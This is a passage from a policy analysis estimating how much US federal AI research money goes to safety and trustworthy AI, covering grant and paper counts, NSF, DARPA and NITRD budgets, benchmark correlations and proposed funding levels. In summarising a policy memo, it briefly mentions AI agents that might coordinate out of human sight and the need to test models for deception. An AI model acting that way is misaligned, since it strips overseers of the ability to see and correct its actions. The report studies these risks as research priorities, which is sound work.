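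Researchers could also label their own projects. The OECD's *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* describes a model trained on researchers' assessments of how their work contributes to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Researchers know their projects better than an outsider who reads an abstract, but they may exaggerate the projects' relevance to a goal that funders favor.

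Whoever supplies the labels, people should check a random set of several hundred grants by hand. The check would show the classifier's precision, which is the proportion of grants it flags that really belong, and its recall, which is the proportion of relevant grants it finds. An estimator can then correct the total:

**corrected number = number flagged × precision ÷ recall**

For example, if a classifier flags 200 grants with a precision of 70% and a recall of 80%, the corrected number is 175. The same correction works for money if the estimator calculates precision and recall in dollars.

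### Counting papers instead of grants

Papers are easier to count than grants because publication databases cover every country and funder. ETO, which has the best-known series of paper counts, defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO's definition covers robustness, interpretability, bias, human control and alignment with human values, but leaves out most privacy research and general improvements in accuracy.

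ETO trained a classifier to apply this definition to titles, abstracts and other publication details, using 83 rules, mostly keyword and text matches. On test articles that people had labeled, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Judging by ETO's scores, about three in ten of those articles concerned safety, a much higher proportion than in AI research as a whole. The classifier's precision on the full literature could therefore be quite different. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of AI papers that aren't about safety, those errors would make up about half of an estimated 2% safety share.

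| Period | AI safety articles worldwide | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 2% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | About 3% (calculated) |

The article count in the first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and Semafor reported the 2% share from that study. The second row comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which adds that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023. Safety's share of all AI research stayed small because the rest of the field grew too.

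The last row combines two newer sources. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with US authors for 2019–2024 and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine at roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Dividing the first total by the second gives 2.8%. Both inputs are rounded and ETO has revised its data, so the apparent increase from 2% may not be real.

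In ETO's edition for 2018–2023, 30% of about 45,000 safety articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The next edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, when US output was higher than in 2018, yet its US total is about 1,700 lower. ETO says it improved its data on authors' affiliations between the two editions, which probably explains the drop. Estimators should therefore not compare US totals from different editions.

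American researchers devote a larger share of their AI papers to safety than researchers worldwide do. Semafor reported that 5% of 172,621 AI papers by US authors from 2017 to 2021 concerned safety, compared with 1% for China. In a similar period, the Federation's areas received about 10% of the computing directorate's AI money, excluding privacy, which ETO mostly leaves out. The directorate may favor these subjects more than US researchers in general do, but the two figures also differ in coverage because ETO's total includes AI papers in medicine and other fields that the directorate rarely funds.

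### Why a share of papers is not a share of dollars

Papers vary widely in cost. Suppose a program produces 10 safety papers at $50,000 each and 90 other papers at $150,000 each, perhaps because the other projects need robots or expensive computing. Safety would account for 10% of the papers but only 3.6% of the money. If the costs were reversed, it would account for 25% of the money.

Counting grants can misstate a field's share of the money even when award sizes differ only modestly. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's NIH data, AI projects were 15.9% of all projects but received 17.7% of the money, because the average AI award was 13.4% larger. No one appears to have published a similar comparison of safety grants with other AI grants, so it is unclear whether a count would overstate or understate safety's share of the money.

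A paper count also includes research that the federal government did not pay for. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon contributed to as many as 761 of the safety articles in ETO's latest data, and philanthropists fund academic work too. Papers often appear years after an agency commits the money, so a surge in 2024 might reflect grants from 2021, or private money that arrived later.

Definitions vary as much among paper counts as among grant counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which compares papers from companies and universities, focuses on problems that arise once people are using AI systems. It notes that an earlier count covered only technical safety work done before release. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post on company publications, warns that even an accurate count may be a doubtful guide to what readers want to know. A company can do safety work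 without publishing it, or publish many safety papers while spending most of its money elsewhere.

Counting only papers that acknowledge a federal grant would make paper counts more relevant to federal spending. It would exclude most privately funded work and make it possible to match each paper to an award amount. But many papers acknowledge several grants, and many grants support several papers, so the estimate would still need a rule for dividing the money. To estimate a share of federal dollars, it is simpler to classify the grants directly.

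## Safety money compared with capability money

By nearly every estimate, federal agencies spend far more on other AI research than on making AI safe or trustworthy. But much of that other research uses AI to study disease, energy, crops or weapons, and is not meant to make AI more capable. The comparison therefore depends on how both capability and safety research are defined.

| Numerator | Denominator | Year and budget stage | Share | Likely error |
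|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's named programs, about $20 million a year | All NSF AI research, nearly $800 million a year | No single year; approximate | 2.5% | Too low, because ordinary programs also fund such work |
| Federal money in those programs, $11.5 million | All NSF AI research, $635.65 million | FY2024; current plan | 1.8% | Too low, for the same reason |
| Federal money in those programs, $4.0 million | All NSF AI research, $965.18 million | FY2025; current plan | 0.4% | Too low, for the same reason |
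| Computing grants mainly about trustworthy AI | AI grants from NSF's computing directorate | FY2018–FY2022; awards | 10–15% | Unclear; the count omits secondary aims but may include misread grants |
| Computing grants at least partly about trustworthy AI | AI grants from NSF's computing directorate | FY2018–FY2022; awards | About 18% | Probably too high, because mixed grants count in full |
| Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, $36.35 million | One DARPA AI project, $96.86 million | FY2019; budgeted | 37.5% | Probably too high for DARPA as a whole |
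| Everything in five NITRD categories, $2,272.4 million | All federal AI R&D, $3,316.1 million | FY2025; request | 68.5% | Far too high; an upper limit |
| Identifiable federal items, $34 million | All federal AI R&D, $3,316.1 million | FY2025; request and plan | 1.0% | Too low; a floor |
| NSF's 10–15% applied to every agency, $332–497 million | All federal AI R&D, $3,316.1 million | FY2025; request | 10–15% | Probably too high |

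### Why the NSF figures differ

The 2.5%, 10–15% and 18% figures all come from the Federation of American Scientists and are compatible. The 2.5% is a share of all NSF's AI money, while the other two are shares of only the computing directorate's AI money, which was 54% of NSF's AI total in the FY2024 plan. If the other directorates funded no trustworthy AI research, the figures can be reconciled as follows.

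| Counting rule | Share | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Named programs, as a share of all NSF AI money | 2.5% | |
| All computing grants mainly about trustworthy AI (midpoint of 10–15%), as a share of all NSF AI money | 6.8% | 2.7 times |
| All computing grants at least partly about trustworthy AI, as a share of all NSF AI money | 9.7% | 1.4 times |
| The same grants, as a share of the computing directorate's AI money | 18% | 1.9 times |

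The three steps multiply to give the full sevenfold gap. The largest step is including grants outside the named programs. The last step changes only the denominator, so it adds no research.

The split between the steps is approximate because the 54% figure comes from a later year than the sampled grants. If other directorates also funded trustworthy AI research, more of the gap would come from the numerator and less from the denominator.

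### Why NSF's share does not fit the whole government

Applying the 10–15% share to the FY2025 request of $3.3 billion gives about $330–500 million for trustworthy AI research. This estimate is fair only if other agencies' AI portfolios resemble the computing directorate's, and NITRD's actual amounts for FY2024 suggest that most do not.

| Agency | AI R&D, FY2024 actual | Share of federal total |
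|---|---|---|
| NIH | $1,270.1 million | 32.5% |
| NSF | $824.9 million | 21.1% |
| Defense, including DARPA | $805.6 million | 20.6% |
| Energy, including NNSA | $467.5 million | 12.0% |
| All others | $543.2 million | 13.9% |

The computing directorate planned to spend $342.18 million on AI that year, about 9% of the federal total. The extrapolation therefore applies a sample from a small and unusual part of the government to the rest.

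NIH matters most to the extrapolation because it is the largest funder. Federal Budget IQ puts NIH's part of the FY2025 request at $1.12 billion, so NIH would have to spend $112–168 million on trustworthy AI for the extrapolation to hold there. NIH has reasons to fund some of this work, such as protecting patients' data or checking whether a diagnostic model works equally well for everyone. But about 77% of its FY2024 AI total was the AI portion of work in other categories, mostly data management, which suggests AI was often a tool for some other purpose.

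Even NIH's AI total is uncertain. In its summary of the FY2025 budget request, the Biden White House put AI research across NIH at $1.6 billion, 43% more than the $1.12 billion. The summary does not include the method used to calculate that figure.

The next table shows how much the federal result depends on agencies outside the Federation's sample. It assumes that 12.5% of the computing directorate's AI money went to trustworthy AI in FY2024 and varies the percentage for all other federal AI research.

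| Assumed share elsewhere | Trustworthy AI money, FY2024 | Share of all federal AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $43 million | 1.1% |
| 2% | $114 million | 2.9% |
| 5% | $221 million | 5.7% |
| 10% | $400 million | 10.2% |

A better sample from the computing directorate would barely narrow this range. Raising the directorate's share from 10% to 15% adds only $17 million, while raising the share everywhere else by one percentage point adds $36 million. Reading a few hundred more abstracts would therefore help more if they came from NIH, Energy or Defense grants than from computing grants.

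The extrapolation is probably too high because health and energy agencies mostly use AI to pursue their own missions. The main reason for doubt is that DARPA, part of the Defense Department, has funded large programs on explaining AI and assuring its safety, so its safety share could be higher than NSF's.

### What identifiable programs add up to

For the same FY2025 request, adding up the items with a clear purpose and a known amount gives a floor of $34 million for safety money, or 1.0% of the request. This consists of $30.0 million for NNSA's planned infrastructure for testing leading AI systems and an assumed $4.0 million of federal money in NSF's named programs.

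Most of this floor is test infrastructure counted as safety research. Without it, $4.0 million remains, or 0.1%. The floor also leaves out DARPA and IARPA programs whose yearly costs are unknown, so the gap between 1% and 10–15% is partly due to missing data.

Including CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI, could raise the floor to 1.4%. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a requested increase of about $16 million would bring the center's budget to $27 million in FY2027. That implies about $11 million in FY2026, compared with $56.0 million enacted for NIST's AI activities as a whole. The 1.4% figure assumes that CAISI also received $11 million in FY2025 and that all of it counted as research.

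DARPA's AI Forward initiative could change the sum far more. The Biden White House requested $310 million for it in FY2025, describing it as research on "trustworthy technology that operates reliably". Counting all of it would raise the floor from $34 million to $344 million, or 10.4% of the total request. That would appear to confirm the extrapolation from NSF.

Counting all of AI Forward's funding as safety money would be a mistake. NITRD later estimated all of DARPA's AI research for FY2025 at $323.9 million, so AI Forward seems to cover nearly the whole portfolio, including work meant mainly to make military AI more capable. The White House was describing a general aim of DARPA's AI research, so estimating the safety share would require amounts for individual programs.

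### Capability and application research

The remaining 85–90% of the computing directorate's AI money paid for both capability and application research. The Federation classified them separately but did not report the money in each. Its list of sampled grants should let someone calculate the split from the award amounts. The next table shows how the comparison would change under different assumed splits, with trustworthy AI fixed at 12.5% of the money.

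| Capability's part of the remaining 87.5% | Capability's share of all AI money | Trustworthy AI money per $1 of capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% | 14 cents |
| 75% | 65.6% | 19 cents |
| 50% | 43.8% | 29 cents |
| 25% | 21.9% | 57 cents |

The first and last rows differ fourfold, although safety funding is the same in both. A writer could stress neglect by dividing by funding for all AI research, or show balance by dividing by funding for capability research alone. Either figure would be correct if the writer named the denominator.

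Comparing safety money with capability research alone better shows whether the government is advancing AI faster than it is learning to make AI safe, because a hospital study that applies an existing model adds little to what AI can do. Total AI spending is a more useful comparison for seeing how an agency sets priorities within its AI budget, because application projects compete for the same money.

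Many grants also combine capability and application research. One of the Federation's examples is a project that develops a new machine-learning method to solve a problem in another field. The Federation would classify it as capability research if the method seemed more central, and as application research if the problem did. This judgment doesn't affect the trustworthy AI total, but it changes every ratio in the table.

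Application research probably makes up a larger share of AI research money across the government than in NSF's computing directorate. NIH, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, the Food and Drug Administration, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture together reported $1,647.8 million for AI in FY2024, or 42% of the total. Their work is mostly medical or agricultural. If the total excluded these five, any given amount of safety money at the other agencies would be 1.7 times as large a share of it.

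Little of the remaining money appears to go to building frontier systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, which come mainly from companies. Federal capability research includes work on vision, planning and efficient hardware, as well as university computing clusters. NITRD says that federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". Spending much more on other AI research than on safety is therefore poor evidence that the government is racing to build more powerful models.

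### Recent money for computing and AI in science

Some of the largest recent announcements concern computing and scientific uses of AI. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, data and other tools they could not easily afford. The Biden White House's FY2025 budget request included $729 million for AI research at NSF, of which $30 million was for the second year of the NAIRR pilot.

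Under the Federation's categories, shared computing would count as capability spending, even if some researchers used it for safety experiments. The NAIRR request is more than seven times the assumed yearly cost of TRAILS, NSF's trustworthy AI institute. The two aren't strictly alternatives, because a team studying how to make models resist attacks may need the computing as much as the grant.

The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Energy Department's supercomputers and data from across the government. On July 22, 2026, the White House promised "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies, but gave no breakdown by agency or year (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

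The President's science adviser told Congress that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). He also said that total federal science funding was set to decline in 2027. The pledge is therefore mostly a plan for using agencies' budgets, some of which Congress had yet to approve, and not a new $5 billion appropriation.

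Several agencies gave their own figures. The figures for Energy, Defense and NASA come from the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), and those for NSF come from GovConWire, a government contracting news site.

| Agency and purpose | Amount | Period and status |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: research awards for 278 projects | Over $250 million | From the department's budget; the largest award runs for three years |
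| Defense | Over $200 million | FY2026; "on track" to commit |
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | FY2027; Congress had not passed the year's spending bills |
| NSF: 20 automated laboratories, with the Astera Institute | $380 million | Period not given |
| NSF: data infrastructure and datasets | Over $80 million, plus up to $100 million | Period not given |
| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for "the next few years" |

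These amounts come to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the pledge. More than half of this total is the Defense Department's FY2027 money. Only part of that money is for the department's best-known project, a computing system for biosecurity. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports $30 million for the project in FY2026 and a projected $150 million in FY2027.

NSF's commitments total up to about $560 million, or 85% of the $655.23 million it requested for all its AI work in FY2027. NSF would have to spread the money over several years, draw on funds outside its AI total or displace other AI projects. Displacing other projects could reduce trustworthiness research, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

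Participants in a related consortium promised more than $800 million on top of the federal money. AIP notes that this may include donated services, such as $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits from Google. These contributions, like Amazon's money for fairness research, should be left out of both the numerator and the denominator when calculating the share of federal AI research money that goes to safety.

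Congress has clearly appropriated two smaller sums. A July 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and NNSA $115 million to apply AI to national security, according to the House Science Committee. The law came four months before the Genesis Mission, so the $265 million was not a response to the mission. Some of that money may be part of the Energy Department's $250 million, so adding the two totals could double-count it.

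Most Genesis research would count as application. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 challenges, including drug discovery, fusion, critical minerals and the design of weapon components. Judging by their titles, none is mainly about making AI safe, although "Software Understanding for National Security" could include related work.

Several challenges have trustworthiness as a secondary aim. A project on childhood cancer would use privacy-preserving methods to train models on records from many hospitals, and one on veterans' health would continuously validate its models to keep them robust and reliable. Counting the full cost of every such project as spending on trustworthy AI would include money that mainly pays for medical research.

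### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Even a perfect record of every grant would not settle how safety funding compares with capability funding, because the same research can serve both aims. A method that keeps a vision system working in fog prevents accidents and lets companies sell the system in more places. Interpretability research can reveal why a model makes dangerous errors, and developers can use the same knowledge to improve its performance. Capability research can also make systems safer, since a more competent model makes fewer accidental mistakes, though it can do more harm if misused.

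One test is whether a safety measure improves automatically as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this test to common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They first collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They combined these into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures.

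They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark:

**capability correlation = rank correlation between capability scores and safety scores**

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means they are reversed. The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that a higher result meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 40% as low.

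| Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Handling language questions chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| Recognizing unaltered photos that are hard for image models | 97.9% |
| Resisting pictures that an attacker has altered slightly | −41.8% |
| Resisting prompts designed to get around a chat model's safeguards | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Avoiding bias (three main benchmarks) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
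| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. The results show that robustness work on naturally difficult photos is hard to distinguish from making a vision model better, while work on deliberate attacks is easier to distinguish. This supports counting a grant to defend an image classifier against altered pictures as safety funding, but the case for counting a grant to recognize unusual photos is weaker.

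The division matters because robustness and safety received about 6% of the computing directorate's AI money, more than any other trustworthy area over the five years. If half of that went to work that mainly tracks capability, excluding it would lower the trustworthy share from 12.5% to 9.5%. The true proportion is unknown because the study examined benchmarks, not grants, so its figure of half can't be applied to the funding.

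The study has other limits that make it risky to reclassify grants based on these results alone. It did not test transparency, which includes interpretability, or the privacy of training data. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any particular technique. For example, larger models may avoid more misconceptions, but a researcher could still find a way to make one model more truthful without making it better at mathematics.

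Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on the same model can separate the two effects, but they argue that later users of a benchmark often stop doing this. They also point out that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

Their definition of AI safety research includes only goals that are measurably separate from general capability, which settles part of the dispute in advance. The definition suits a funder who wants to pay for progress that companies would not make anyway, but it is less suitable for a hospital, whose patients benefit from a more reliable model whether or not the improvement also made it more capable.

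The right category for a grant can also change over time. The researchers suggest that some older robustness benchmarks, which now track capability, may have measured something distinct in earlier models. A grant from FY2018 could therefore have been reasonable safety research when NSF approved it and look like capability research today. An estimator should judge it by what the applicants and reviewers could have known at the time.

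The study also notes that applicants may present capability research as safety research to appeal to funders, but it does not measure how often they do this.

### One grant under three rules

Suppose NSF awards $600,000 for a new image-recognition method that improves accuracy and makes the model's decisions easier to interpret. The grant is part of a $10 million portfolio that also contains $1.0 million of research that is clearly about safety and $8.4 million that is clearly about capability.

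| Rule for the mixed grant | Safety money | Safety's share of the portfolio | Safety money per $1 of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all of it as safety | $1.6 million | 16% | 19 cents |
| Count none of it as safety | $1.0 million | 10% | 11 cents |
| Count half of it as safety | $1.3 million | 13% | 15 cents |

The choice of rule matters more when safety money is compared with capability money alone, because moving the grant changes both numbers in the ratio. Compared with the "none" rule, the "all" rule raises safety's share of the portfolio by 60% and its ratio to capability research by 71%.

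The "all" rule also makes double counting easy. If one estimator counts the whole grant as safety and another counts it as capability, their totals add to $10.6 million for a $10 million portfolio. Anyone combining their figures into a ratio must first choose a single rule for both.

Splitting the grant in half avoids that problem, but 50% is arbitrary. The researchers might spend nine-tenths of their time on accuracy and add a short analysis of interpretability at the end. A budget broken down by task would give a better percentage, although one experiment can serve both aims.

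The Federation's results give a share of about 18% if partly trustworthy grants are counted in full, about 15% if they are counted at half, and about 12.5% if they are left out. For a single headline figure, sorting grants by main aim is the most practical rule, because it counts each dollar once and does not require guessing how researchers divide their time. Publishing the 18% figure beside it would show how much money depends on the treatment of mixed grants.

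## Yardsticks for judging the share

Whether 5% is a small share depends on the standard used. For federal AI research, a standard could come from what the government reports or reserves for comparable work in other fields, or from what people have proposed spending on AI. Most of these standards measure something different from the estimates of the current share, so they need adjusting before they can be compared with those estimates.

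### Nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a meter. Like NITRD, it publishes a yearly supplement to the President's budget and divides the money among program component areas. Its areas, however, include one for responsible development. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request*, list all five:

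- foundational research
- applications, devices and systems
- research infrastructure and instrumentation
- education and workforce development
- responsible development of nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's newest supplement, the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*, came out on April 9, 2026, and covers FY2024, FY2025 and the FY2026 request. The request is $1.45 billion for 10 agencies. The summary gives no amount for responsible development, so that category's share has to be calculated from the category tables in the full supplement. FY2024 is the best year to compare with AI because it is the latest with actual AI amounts.

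Responsible development covers research on whether nanomaterials harm people or the environment, along with ethical, legal and social questions. This work is easier to separate from the rest of nanotechnology than safety research is from the rest of AI. Testing whether a particle damages the lungs doesn't make it a better coating, whereas much robustness research also makes AI more capable. A nanotechnology share therefore includes fewer projects whose classification is debatable than any AI share that counts robustness.

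The nanotechnology total also includes education and shared equipment. If those made up 20% of the total, a category with 5% of the total would have 6.25% of the remaining research money. Anyone using the percentage as a yardstick for AI would have to decide whether to count university computing clusters and training in the AI total too.

Even without a matching percentage, nanotechnology is a useful precedent for reporting. A law requires the National Nanotechnology Initiative to review its current and planned investments by category, so readers can track spending on responsible development from year to year, which they can't do for AI safety.

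### The Human Genome Project

NIH and the Energy Department, the two main federal funders of the Human Genome Project (1990–2003), set aside roughly 3–5% of their yearly genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social implications. Actual federal AI R&D funding in FY2024 was $3,911.3 million, so the same percentages would be $117–196 million.

The set-aside paid for research on the consequences of genetic knowledge, such as who may see a person's test results and whether employers or insurers could use them. It was not meant to make DNA sequencing more reliable. The closest match in AI is research on ethical and societal implications, which NITRD listed as a priority separate from safety and security. Some fairness and privacy research would qualify, but a project to defend an image classifier against attack would not.

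The comparison can mislead in either direction. If 10% of AI research money went to trustworthiness but nearly all of that paid for technical work on robustness, the share would look generous beside the genome project's 5%, even though a smaller share went to the subjects that 5% was reserved for. An agency could also match the 5% with legal and social research alone and fund no work on technical failures.

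The genome project had a defined goal and two main funders, which made it simple to reserve a share of its budget. Federal AI research is spread over about twenty agencies, and much of it consists of small parts of medical, energy and military projects. A hospital study that uses an existing model to sort records may raise serious privacy questions but few questions about keeping AI under control. A flat percentage for every agency would not account for how much these questions vary between projects.

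*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the Washington AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also cites the genome project as a precedent for AI, but as a public good that later researchers could build on. This is an argument for paying for shared tools and knowledge, and it doesn't depend on the ethics set-aside or imply any percentage.

### Levels proposed for AI

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the most direct percentage. It says agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to assurance and security. That would be $196–391 million of the FY2024 total.

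The 5–10% is better read as a feasible first step than as a target, because it concerns only whether agencies could begin the memo's program without new money from Congress. According to the memo, they could start at a smaller scale, but the program's full aims need dedicated funding. The memo doesn't calculate how much research would be enough.

It also describes a transfer, so it would add to what agencies already spend. Estimates of the current share for trustworthy AI across the government range from about 1% to 10%, depending on what agencies other than NSF fund. If agencies moved another 5%, the share could be about 6% to 15%.

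Nor does the memo cover the same ground as those estimates. It concentrates on three problems:

- **Unexpected abilities and behavior.** Researchers cannot reliably predict what larger systems will be able to do, so the memo calls for better ways to test for deception and for help with cyberattacks or weapons.
- **Security of hardware and infrastructure.** Developers need to protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, from theft and tampering.
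- **Many AI agents working at once.** Agents, meaning systems that act with little supervision, might coordinate out of human sight or turn a small failure into a much larger one.

This list would exclude most fairness research but include some work on securing data centers, though such work had no obvious place in the Federation's own count of NSF grants. So an NSF share of 10–15% for trustworthy AI doesn't mean NSF has already met the memo's 5–10%.

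A fellow in an AI safety policy program wrote the memo before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The memo proposed a consortium led by DARPA and NSF, with companies supplying models and computing, which is similar to the later design of AI Forge.

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) proposes a dollar amount instead of a percentage. Written for the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy research group, it calls for $1.5 billion over five years for a single line of research, neuro-symbolic AI for safety-critical uses. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbols and rules. A use is safety-critical if a failure would harm people or the environment.

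Carchidi argues that today's most versatile models come with no guarantee of performance. A guarantee would require accuracy (correct outputs for the intended use) and consistency (the same output for the same input). He says language models lack both, and that their reliability has not improved as much as their benchmark scores. Airplanes and nuclear plants had to meet a stricter standard before people depended on them.

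He also draws on the defense analyst Mary Cummings, who judges generative AI by the Pentagon's nine technology readiness levels. Levels 1–3 cover basic research, 4–6 cover testing and validation, and 7–9 cover use in real systems. In her view, generative AI largely skipped the middle levels, while drones went through 30 years of military research. If she is right, much of the missing work is testing and validation, and a count limited to research would leave some of it out.

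The $1.5 billion comes to $300 million a year, or 7.7% of FY2024 AI R&D. Carchidi wants the government's AI initiative office to coordinate the investments with NITRD. Both would have coordinating roles, so agencies would still have to find the money in their own budgets or get it from Congress. Some of that funding might already exist, since DARPA's CLARA program supports similar research.

Carchidi also proposes that NSF start a research institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI, at $80–100 million over five years. That is four to five times the award for TRAILS.

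The next table puts these levels on a common basis. It uses the actual FY2024 total throughout, although the proposals concern later years.

| Level | Yearly amount | Share of federal AI R&D | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome project's set-aside, applied to AI | $117–196 million | 3–5% | Ethical, legal and social research |
| Federation of American Scientists memo | $196–391 million | 5–10% | Assurance and security research, with money taken from other AI work |
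| Carchidi, main proposal | $300 million | 7.7% | Safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI |
| Carchidi, NSF institute | $16–20 million | 0.4–0.5% | One application of neuro-symbolic AI |

The first three rows fall in a similar range, but that is weak evidence that 3–10% is the right level, because they cover different research and nobody derived them from a shared estimate of need. Carchidi's main proposal also depends on one technical approach, neuro-symbolic methods. If those methods made systems more capable without making them dependable, an estimator might later reclassify much of the $300 million a year as capability research.

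Proposals to increase total AI funding also matter when judging safety's share. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created, called for $32 billion in nondefense AI R&D by FY2026. Actual investment has been about a tenth of that. A safety budget of $300 million would be about 9% of $3.2 billion but only 0.9% of $32 billion. Someone who wants more AI research and more safety research could therefore get both and still see safety's share fall.

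### Would a large investment pay for itself?

A percentage shows how safety funding compares with other AI research funding, but not whether the research is worth its cost. In March 2026, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

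An ordinary cost-benefit study predicts how much good a program will do and compares that with its cost. This is very hard for AI safety, since nobody knows how many accidents a given research program would prevent. Break-even analysis starts from the cost and works out how effective the program would have to be. Readers can then judge whether that much success is believable. In its simplest form:

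**reduction in losses needed = cost of the research ÷ losses expected without it**

The calculation below uses an investment of $10 billion. The losses are invented to show the method and are not RAND's results.

| Losses from AI expected without the research | Reduction needed to recover $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 1% |

The result depends heavily on the expected losses, which are also the least certain input. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites an earlier RAND study he wrote with David Frelinger. They described plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, by analogy with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. To recover $10 billion, the research would have to prevent ten incidents if they typically cost $1 billion each, or a thousand if they cost $10 million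 each.

If a rare catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, research that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion on average. That can justify a large program even if the catastrophe probably never happens. But the estimate depends on a tiny change in probability that no one can measure, and analysts who disagree about that change may have no evidence to settle it.

Several other assumptions can move the break-even point:

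- **Timing.** A loss prevented in ten years is worth less than money spent today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each dollar counts as 74 cents, so the research would have to prevent 14 incidents of $1 billion instead of ten.
- **What companies would have done anyway.** If they would have prevented half of the same incidents themselves, the public program would have to contribute to preventing 20 for ten to count in its favor.
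- **Limits to prevention.** Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If research could remove no more than 5% of losses, a $10 billion program would break even only with expected losses of at least $200 billion.
- **Benefits from wider use.** The Federation's memo cites polling in which 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and argues that low trust slows adoption. If better assurance also brought $5 billion in benefits from wider use, preventing $5 billion in losses would be enough.

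The last two assumptions pull in opposite directions, and research isn't the only way to influence either. Jackson thinks a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them. A firm might avoid more damage by limiting what an AI agent can do on its network than by waiting for researchers to understand the model better. To justify research in particular, an analyst should compare it with such measures as well as with doing nothing.

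RAND lists Good Ventures among the donors whose gifts supported Jackson's paper, and says its donors have no influence over its findings. Good Ventures also helped pay for NSF's program on safe learning systems.

Current spending matters too, because the first grants in a field may go to the best projects. An average return for $10 billion would then overstate the value of the last billion. $10 billion spread evenly over five years is $2 billion a year, or about half of all federal AI R&D spending in FY2024. Estimates of trustworthy AI spending for that year range from about $43 million to $400 million, so the increase could be 5 to 47 times the existing amount. At the high end, finding enough qualified researchers could be harder than finding the money. The Federation's memo proposes a fellowship of around $40 million a year, including a grant budget, partly to increase the number of qualified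 researchers.

Passing the test would mean only that an investment was better than nothing. A vaccine program or a new electricity grid might pass by a wider margin, and the calculation doesn't show what share of AI research should go to safety.

### Do companies spend too little?

The usual economic argument for public research money begins with spillovers, the benefits to people other than those who paid for the work. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, makes this argument for AI research in general.

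In AI safety, for example, a company could spend $10 million to develop a test that finds dangerous faults in AI models. The test would save the company $6 million and, once public, would save competitors another $20 million. Society would gain $16 million after costs, but the company would lose $4 million, so it would have no commercial reason to develop the test.

Economists have studied returns to research since Zvi Griliches began publishing on them in the 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* notes that later scholars documented knowledge spreading between firms, industries and countries. This literature supports public research spending in general, including research to make AI more capable. It justifies a larger share for safety only if companies neglect safety research more than other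 AI research.

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, told Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. One company's accident might then reduce sales across the industry. Since the company would bear only part of those losses, it would have too little reason to prevent the accident.

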